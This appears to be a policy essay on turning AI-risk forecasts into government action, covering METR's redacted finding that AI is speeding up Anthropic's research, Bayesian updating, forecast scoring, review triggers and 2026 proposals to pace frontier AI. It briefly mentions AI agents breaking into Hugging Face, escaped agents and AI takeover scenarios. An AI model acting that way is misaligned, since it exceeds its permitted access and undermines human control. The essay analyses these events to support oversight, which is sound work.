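Tadepalli thinks extra computing power explains much of the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from computing power for experiments. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The formula from that analysis, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, shows how this could happen. If labour and computing power for research grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. AI's share would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

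Davidson assumes that growth in computing power has not accelerated, so the two disagree about a fact that Anthropic could supply. The answer also affects policy, because if Tadepalli is right, a limit on computing power for research would slow progress more than Cotra's account suggests.

Computing power could also limit future gains. An experiment that AI prepares in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how closely METR examined computing power.

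Others doubt that benchmark gains carry over to research itself, where people have to decide which problem to work on. METR's finding covers tasks with clear answers. In November, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". These weaknesses are a good reason to expect full automation later than the benchmark trend implies, but not to dismiss the speed-up so far, because people can choose the problems while AI does the rest.

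Someone can revise an estimate only slightly without being sceptical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, revised little because the news was roughly as expected. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for the model Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and so had more to revise.

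Other forecasters revised much more. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to 12 months. Davidson was less confident than Lifland and colleagues that progress would run away, and thought either outcome was still possible. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and thought this alone would be more than people could handle.

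### What an agency could conclude from the redacted report

An agency that read only the public version could justifiably conclude that Anthropic was improving its models faster on well-specified tasks, probably about twice as fast, and that AI was contributing to the speedup. It should put AI's share anywhere from under half to more than 80%. It could not conclude that other companies had accelerated as much, or that researchers' labour had become ten times as productive.

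How far the agency should revise a risk estimate depends on how much it trusts METR's judgement of evidence that the agency cannot see. METR disclosed its conflict of interest and the importance of the redactions, which is a reason to trust it. But it also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

The official who gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 30% chance therefore put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2.2%. If METR's public findings are twice as likely in a world of rapid progress as in one of slow progress, Bayes' rule raises the 30% to 46% and the 2.2% to 2.8%. Likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 3 would give catastrophe estimates of 2.6% and 3.3%. An official who had already taken account of Anthropic's estimate for Opus 5.5 should use a ratio near the low end of that range, to avoid counting the same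 acceleration twice.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing figures are the computing power Anthropic used for experiments each month and the number of researchers it employed. If both stayed on their old trends, AI's help would be the most likely explanation. If computing power for experiments was twice its trend, the labour gain in the table would halve, from 6.3 to 3.1. Anthropic could give these figures to a government in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

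Scores for the next few models would help show whether the acceleration lasts, especially on private tests that Anthropic cannot tune its models for. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, so the earlier trend was about 15. If progress returned to the old pace, models after a year would score 14 points lower than if the recent trend continued, which would be easy to see. If the trend were 1.63 times the old one, they would score only about four or five points lower, and the uncertainty interval for a single model can be wider than that. New scores could therefore reveal a temporary jump within a year, but it would take longer to distinguish a doubling from a smaller lasting acceleration.

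Neither kind of data would directly show what AI caused. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning some small research projects to use its newest internal model and others to use one from six months earlier, with equal computing power. Evaluators would compare how long the teams took to reach results agreed in advance. The trial would delay some of the company's work, and it would measure only the gain from six months of better AI, not the whole gain from using AI. But it would replace emoji polls with measured completion times, and METR could publish the ratio of the two groups' times without revealing their projects.

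## Checking whether revisions were sound

An official who revises estimates for a year has a file of dated probabilities and a reason for each change. By then the outcomes of some forecasts will be known, so the official can score them. The worst disasters will probably not have happened, which proves little about the estimates. But the way an estimate changed can still show whether the official tends to overreact or underreact to news.

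### Scores and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur.

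Suppose three officials forecast the same 20 events. Ten look more likely than the rest, and five of those ten happen. One of the other ten also happens, for a total of six.

| Official | Forecast for the ten likelier events | Forecast for the other ten | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 |
| Second | 50% | 10% | Yes | 0.17 |
| Third | 90% | 10% | No | 0.25 |

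The first official is perfectly calibrated but of little use to a minister choosing between precautions. The third official sorted the events as well as the second, but was so overconfident that saying 50% every time would have scored just as well. But small samples can mislead. If ten events each have a 50% chance, seven or more will happen about 17% of the time.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 0.3% chance scores 0.994, and someone who gave it a 0.003% chance scores 0.9999. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, at 5.8 and 10.4. Neither score helps much while no disaster happens, because quiet years are only weak evidence about a rare risk.

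### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proposed a test that works even before the outcome is known. It compares two quantities:

movement = sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Before the test for hacking skill, for example, the official's estimate was 20%. The test had an 84% chance of a clean result, which would lower the estimate to 9.5%, and a 16% chance of an alarm, which would raise it to 75%.

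expected movement = 0.84 × 0.105² + 0.16 × 0.55² = 0.058

expected fall in uncertainty = 0.16 − (0.84 × 0.086 + 0.16 × 0.1875) = 0.058

The equality holds only on average. An alarm would have made the official less certain, raising uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.19.

For a revision from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's revisions average zero, so this expression does too. Forecasters who overreact or forget earlier evidence show more movement than their gain in certainty justifies, while those who underreact show less.

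Suppose another official's estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attack will close a British port before 2028 run 30%, 50%, 35%, 60%, 40%.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.040 | −0.040 |
| 50% to 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 35% to 60% | 0.0625 | −0.0125 |
| 60% to 40% | 0.040 | 0 |
| Total | 0.165 | −0.030 |

After four changes of mind, the official is slightly less certain than at the start. This suggests overreaction, though a rational forecaster could also follow this pattern after a run of contradictory news. If an attack does close a port, the last step to 100% will bring the total movement to 0.525, compared with an expected 0.21 for a question that starts at 30%. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound allows a rational forecaster to show at least that much movement up to 40% of the time. The same bound requires a total of 4.2 for 95%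 confidence that the official was irrational, and 0.525 also falls well short of what tighter bounds require.

Underreaction is even harder to prove from one series. Suppose an official estimates a 10% chance of a disaster over ten years and lowers the figure by about one percentage point after each quiet year. Total movement is about 0.001, while uncertainty falls by 0.09. The official has done nothing wrong, because the estimate would have moved a lot only if the disaster had happened.

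The remedy is to pool many unrelated questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 15 completed questions that start at 30%, or about 1,000 that start at 0.3%. The test is therefore impractical for forecasts of catastrophes, but an official can apply it to ordinary forecasts by the same people. The results should carry over to some extent, because the tendency to revise too much seems stable. Among forecasters who made many estimates, excess movement in one half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other half.

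Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people's forecasts of 291 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In sports betting markets, the two were nearly equal. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm moved 7% too little, although they were well calibrated.

Someone can pass a calibration check and still revise badly. Suppose half of all models have some skill, and a test for it is right 75% of the time. A forecaster who remembers only the latest result will put the chance that a model has the skill at 75% after a pass and 25% after a fail. Those estimates will be right as often as stated, but they ignore all the earlier results. The movement test detects this error, but not when someone ignores a report altogether, so an official also has to check that important evidence appears in the file.

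### Small steps and strong evidence

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) examined a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. It found that the most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while less skilled forecasters made occasional large revisions or kept restating their first answer.

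Frequent revisers also tended to know more about the subject and to look at more information, so the small steps may partly result from skill. The researchers describe in Scientific American how they gave about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training. The trained forecasters then revised in smaller, more frequent steps and were more accurate. But the training could have improved their accuracy in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that smaller steps alone would help.

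Strong evidence should change an estimate a lot, and weak evidence only a little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If an official's estimate is 20%, a news story with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 justifies raising it to just under 22%, while a test result with a ratio of 20 justifies raising it to 83%. Someone who monitors AI reads weak evidence nearly every day, and may be so used to small changes that they raise the estimate only to 40% after a rare strong result. Writing down the likelihood ratio before calculating the new probability makes both mistakes easier to see.

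### The 2022 tournament and its surprises

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They had four months to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

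By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports. These are the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
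| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question alone, these figures give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The same rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so the four results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. Because they were not, the combined chance could have been as high as 2.3%.

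The forecasters did not consistently underestimate technology. They overestimated progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, expecting it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50. Across all scored questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was more accurate than its individual members' forecasts but still did not beat the trend. Officials should therefore score a trend line alongside the experts' forecasts to see whether expert judgement improves accuracy.

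### The expert panel's revisions in spring 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 (Wave 8) how much AI would affect society by 2040. Respondents used a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8, the "technology of the century", and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

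*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that a group's forecast can change because its membership changes, so comparing the same people matters. Here, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the rest changed it by one level or less.

Nobody can score the 2040 forecast yet, but another question in the same survey suggests the panel was underreacting. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task a model could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

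Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would give about 3.4 hours by December, and doubling every 4.2 months would give about six. The experts' median matched METR's long-run trend, although METR's data since 2023 already pointed to the faster doubling. Because the 80% figures are uncertain and this is only one question, the result is a reason to watch for underreaction but cannot establish it.

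### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes how the forecasts of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have changed. The table shows the date by which each thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving. The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks, though some of the early forecasts used looser definitions. The last row applies the shift of about 18 months reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

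| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Critics could see the dates moving later and then earlier as a sign that the forecasts are worthless. Augenblick and Rabin's test cannot settle this for dates, because it relies on probabilities staying between 0 and 1, which limits how far a rational forecaster can expect them to move. If the two forecasters had also recorded the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 each time, outsiders could include those figures in a test.

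Recording the reasons for each change shows whether forecasters were responding to new evidence or correcting their own model. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later, mainly because it had changed its model and less because of new evidence (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). The old date was therefore partly a modelling mistake. In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier, largely because of evidence that included new METR results and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

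Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row. If earlier and later revisions had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been about 3%. The run may mean that Lifland underreacted to a period of fast progress. However, a rational forecaster can expect many small revisions in one direction and a few large ones in the other, and anyone who looks through enough forecasts will find such a run by luck.

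The group also graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). In February it found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates only slightly. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because three methods of forecasting automated coding gave nearly the same answer. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views.

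Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger revision. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August model had assigned this outcome a probability of less than 4%. They now estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A surprise that large can mean that the model, the new measurement, or both were wrong. Suppose someone gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance beforehand, and thought METR's evidence had an 80% chance of pointing to such a speed-up if it was real and a 10% chance if it was not. By Bayes' rule, they should raise the 4% to 25%, which is too low to treat the speed-up as established. Justifying a larger revision would take more trust in METR or additional evidence. The group cited several other sources, and it published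 possible reasons why its model failed without settling on one.

Anyone comparing two forecasts should first check that they estimate the same thing under the same assumptions. Several newspapers exaggerated the change in the group's forecast by comparing the most likely year it gave in 2025 with the median date it gave later. The August forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition the group had not applied consistently before.

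### Short-term accuracy and rare catastrophes

The 2022 tournament produced no evidence that the people who best predict the next year of AI progress are also the best judges of catastrophic risk. When the organisers compared participants' accuracy on the scored questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. But there were only 38 scored questions, many of them not about AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship.

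Forecasters who are more accurate about AI progress may also be more accurate about AI risk, since careful forecasters may handle evidence well whatever the subject. The experts were also less wrong about AI progress than the superforecasters and, in Karger and colleagues' study, more worried about AI. But forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the harm it will cause.

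The official who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow can use a short-term record to check only part of that estimate. The record helps show how likely rapid progress is, so it can move the overall risk anywhere between 1% and 5%. It gives little help in deciding whether the 5% should have been 0.5% or 20%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Others expect human-level AI much later because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. High scores are therefore evidence against a late forecast if it was based on expecting low scores, but not if it was based on doubts about the benchmarks.

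Forecasts of smaller harms are a better test of judgement about large ones. For example, the panel forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026, and once the FBI publishes its figure, an official can see who came closest and why. Forecasts of how often safeguards fail, or how quickly companies contain an escaped agent, would be just as useful, because a catastrophe would probably involve such failures.

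### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts about as well as strong human teams, at least in contests. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting competitions, compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of AI "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with ten professionals leading the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring, but it had been 20 points a year earlier. In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, 2026).

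Team comparisons are fairer than some earlier comparisons. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it compared a single model's forecasts with the median of many people's, which gave the people the benefit of averaging. The Metaculus results do not show that AI has overtaken the best individual forecasters, or that it is equally good at questions about the distant future.

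The tools around a model also affect how well it forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the top five bots in an autumn 2025 tournament beat the same models without extra tools by 5 to 11 points per question, equivalent to around nine months of progress in the underlying models. Bots that used more research services also tended to score better. A government that tests a model without such tools may therefore underestimate what automated forecasting can do.

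AI systems are useful for monitoring mainly because they can make so many forecasts. A department could have them forecast several hundred questions every week, including many that will be settled within months, and quickly collect enough series of forecasts for the movement test. It could also ask a system the same question with and without a new report. If the report raises the estimate from 4% to 4.6%, the implied likelihood ratio is about 1.16, which the official can compare with their own.

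An AI system may give different answers to the same question on the same evidence. Augenblick and Rabin show that random errors with standard deviation s add about 2s² to the movement at each revision. If s is three percentage points, the errors add about 0.66 to the movement of a daily forecast over a year, more than twice the movement expected on any single question without them. Averaging 25 answers each day would cut the added movement to under 0.03.

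Averaging will not remove errors that several systems share, so the department should also have a smaller panel of people answer the same questions, and investigate when their answers diverge from the systems'. It should also avoid relying on one company's model to forecast that company's risks.

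## Turning estimates into review dates, triggers and reports

An official's 4% estimate of the chance of a costly attack on a hospital can help protect hospitals only if somebody revises it before it goes out of date, decides in advance what figure would justify spending money, and explains it to ministers in a form they can use.

### How often to review

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold between one annual report and the next. An official can set the interval between reviews by deciding how much growth to tolerate:

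months between reviews = D × log₂(g)

Here D is the doubling time in months and g is the growth the official will accept before the next review. An official who will accept a doubling should review every 3.6 months at the fast rate and every seven months at the slow rate.

| Time between reviews | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling | Growth at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
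| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

If the horizon has grown tenfold, an estimate that assumed the old one needs checking, although the growth does not make an attack ten times as likely. The time it takes to write a report adds to the delay. If the next *International AI Safety Report* appears in February 2027, readers of the current edition will by then be relying on evidence that is 14 months old. In 14 months, horizons grow about 15-fold at the fast rate and fourfold at the slow rate.

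Reviews on fixed dates are hard for ministers to postpone, and they catch slow changes that no single event would reveal. But a change that happens at a random time goes unreviewed for half the interval on average, which is three months if reviews are half-yearly. Reviews triggered by events happen sooner, if somebody notices the event. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends both a quarterly or half-yearly review cycle and "if-then" triggers that tighten controls automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear.

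Each interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* covers one subject, so publishing one doesn't require rewriting the whole report. This made it possible for the second update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) to show before the end of 2025 that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. The first update still came out more than eight months after the full report.

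The EU's code of practice uses both review dates and triggers. A company that signs the code gives the AI Office a report on each covered model before putting the model on the market. The company has to update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The six-month deadline matters because the company itself judges whether its case still holds. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for American law has a similar schedule, with a risk report at least every six months and a yearly review of which developers the law covers.

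### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L that has probability p. On average it saves p × L, so it is worth taking if:

p > C/L

Suppose a year's extra protection for hospital networks costs £3 million and would avert an attack costing £100 million. The protection is worth buying if the probability of the attack that year is above 3%, so it is worth buying at the official's estimate of 4%.

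Most precautions only partly work. If this one would prevent 60% of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(0.6 × L), or 5%, and the official should no longer buy it at an estimated risk of 4%. Officials therefore need to estimate a precaution's effectiveness about as accurately as the risk itself.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if it brings information. With the fully effective precaution, suppose a test due in one month will move the 4% estimate to either 8% (a one-in-three chance) or 2%.

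| Plan | Expected cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | £4 million |
| Buy a year's protection now | £3 million |
| Wait a month, then buy only if the risk is 8% | £2.6 million |
| Rent protection for a month at £250,000, then renew only if the risk is 8% | £2.4 million |

Waiting is better than buying the protection immediately, because the official will probably learn that it is unnecessary. Renting is better still, because it covers the hospitals in the meantime. An official who is unsure should look for a precaution that can be stopped after a month before assuming that the only options are to act or wait.

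### Harm that nobody can undo

If a harm lasts, L has to include the losses in all the later years. A loss of £100 million a year for ten years totals £1 billion, which lowers the threshold for the £3 million precaution from 3% to 0.3%. Information is also less valuable if it may arrive too late to use.

Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI development by how easily they could recover. AI companies' political influence is reversible. The spread of untracked chips is difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but the finished model can run on a few. Taking precautions before training can therefore be much easier for a government than achieving the same degree of control afterwards.

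Precautions can be irreversible too, and people disagree about whether a halt to AI development could be reversed. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people would not forget about something so useful, and considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to a long stagnation. wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

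The dispute matters less for small precautions. When Anthropic announced a short delay to its own work in November 2026, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence that not every delay frightens investors away. The rule also needs a finite L, because if officials treat the possible loss as infinite, it recommends any precaution, whatever it costs.

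### Writing a trigger

A trigger is a result agreed in advance to set off a review or another action. It needs five parts, shown here for an invented plan to protect hospitals:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 50% time horizon of the best downloadable model on private hacking tasks, with the best available tools |
| Level | 26 hours |
| Margin for error | Already in the level, which is well below the danger point of 167 hours |
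| Who decides | The health minister, on the advice of a named official |
| By when | Within 30 days, after which the protection starts unless the minister has published reasons against it |

The level comes from working backwards. Suppose officials think that the protection becomes worth its cost once criminals can download a model with a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The measurement could be too low by a factor of two. The horizon also keeps growing while people act: up to three months until the next test, one month to decide and two to install the protection. The formula is:

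trigger level = danger level ÷ (measurement error × 2^(delay/D))

With a six-month delay and a 3.6-month doubling time, the level is 26 hours. Testing every month instead of every three would cut the delay to four months and raise the level to 39 hours, so frequent testing lets a government wait longer before acting without taking more risk. With a six-month delay and a seven-month doubling time, the level would be 46 hours.

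A trigger can also link a measure of risk to a measure of protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes rules under which, if risk reaches one level, protection must reach another, and the company pauses if it cannot provide that protection. For example, once a model can do a month's worth of hacking, its safeguards might have to withstand 200 hours of attempts by skilled testers to get past them.

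Companies' own triggers were mostly much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, often without making clear who could order a pause. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, which would allow all of them to relax their standards together. The scores involve judgement and cover what companies wrote, not what they did. Some companies have since become more specific, as Anthropic did with its threshold for accelerated research. A company that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make much of the improvement without new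 science.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A lower trigger level catches more real dangers but causes more false alarms. Suppose a serious danger arises in one year out of ten and costs £100 million unless hospitals take the precaution.

| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Goes off in dangerous years | 90% | 60% |
| Goes off in safe years | 20% | 2% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 67% | 23% |
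| Average yearly cost if the precaution costs £3 million | £1.8 million | £4.2 million |
| Average yearly cost if the precaution costs £30 million | £9.1 million | £6.3 million |

The sensitive trigger is better for the cheap precaution, even though two-thirds of its alarms are false, and the strict trigger is better for the expensive one. A government can use both by attaching cheap measures to low thresholds and expensive ones to high thresholds. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that legislation authorise such graduated measures in advance. They would begin with demands for more information, testing and safeguards, and could end with limits on a developer's access to computing power.

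The table assumes that people keep responding to alarms. If repeated false alarms led half of the hospitals to ignore the sensitive trigger, its yearly cost with the cheap precaution would rise from £1.8 million to £5.9 million, and the strict trigger would be better. Research on tornado warnings suggests that the effect is real. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false. Officials can limit this effect by saying beforehand how many alarms they expect to be false, and by calling the lowest step a review instead of a warning.

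### Automatic triggers and discretion

With an automatic trigger, companies know what to expect, and a minister under pressure will find it hard to ignore. But it can go off when it shouldn't, or fail to when it should. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, for example, one old model's measured time horizon fell by more than half. And a trigger based on hacking scores would not have gone off when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because people were alarmed by the agents' conduct, not their scores.

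Discretion lets officials respond to surprises, but they can always find a reason to delay. A reasonable compromise is to make the review and the least burdensome measures automatic, and let a named person cancel them or go further, provided that person publishes the reasons in either case. The trigger should also state what happens when the test changes. For example, it could require officials to run both the old and new versions for one round and act if either reaches its threshold.

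### Reporting to ministers and the public

A report should print the number beside the word, with a range, because words alone conceal changes. British intelligence analysts use a scale on which a "remote chance" means up to about 5% and "highly unlikely" means roughly 10–20%. A risk that rises from 1% to 4% is still a remote chance on this scale, and a risk of 8% falls between the two terms.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) found that telling people about uncertainty reduced their trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers. This is some reassurance for officials who fear that ranges make them look ignorant.

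The minister also needs to know why the figure changed. A dated log can show this in a few lines, as in this invented example for the chance of a costly hospital attack within the next 12 months:

| Date | Estimate | Range | Reason for the change | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 4% | 1–10% | First estimate | None |
| March 2027 | 3% | 1–9% | New model had a clean result on a hacking test | One assessor of five stayed at 4%, suspecting weak elicitation |
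| June 2027 | 6% | 2–14% | Downloadable model passed the same test's alarm level (likelihood ratio about 2) | One assessor said 10%, expecting criminals to adopt it quickly |

Nobody should overwrite an old entry, even an embarrassing one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was adapting sensibly or lowering its standards. Recording dissent by name or number also lets the body check later whether the minority was right more often than the majority.

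If some evidence is secret, the report can still describe what it leaves out. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a table listing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A government could do the same with classified tests, so readers know how much they are relying on its word.

### Pressure from politicians and companies

Political pressure to change an estimate will be strongest when it is close to a threshold. If a costly precaution starts at 5%, a minister who opposes it has a reason to want an estimate of 6% lowered to 4%. It helps if analysts alone estimate the probability and the minister openly decides what to spend. The minister can then reject the precaution as too expensive without asking anyone to change the estimate. Announcing publication dates a year ahead, as statistical offices do, stops officials from holding back a bad figure until after an election.

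Companies may understate a danger to avoid regulation, but sceptics also suspect them of overstating it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that some see such warnings as business strategy. The computer scientist Mark Riedl called self-improvement a "hype train" that the big companies were jumping on. An agency needs staff who can check both kinds of claim without relying on the companies' experts.

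Companies also help design the measurements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest depended. If legislators passed the override first, they would give up the states' rules before anyone knew whether the federal tests worked.

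### Proposals from 2026

Several proposals from 2026 would tie action to measured capability. The most prominent come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident could have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

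Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for legislation, while still rejecting a pause. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to compulsory outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The remaining two principles would limit speed:

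- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not proceed without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed its next pretraining run from November to at least January. It may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

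Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would also depend on progress in safety. As Kaplan describes them, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Dean and Larsen would instead cap the share of computing power used for capabilities research, a limit that requires no judgement about how dangerous a model is.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain, and Dean and Larsen did the same for their cap:

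| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
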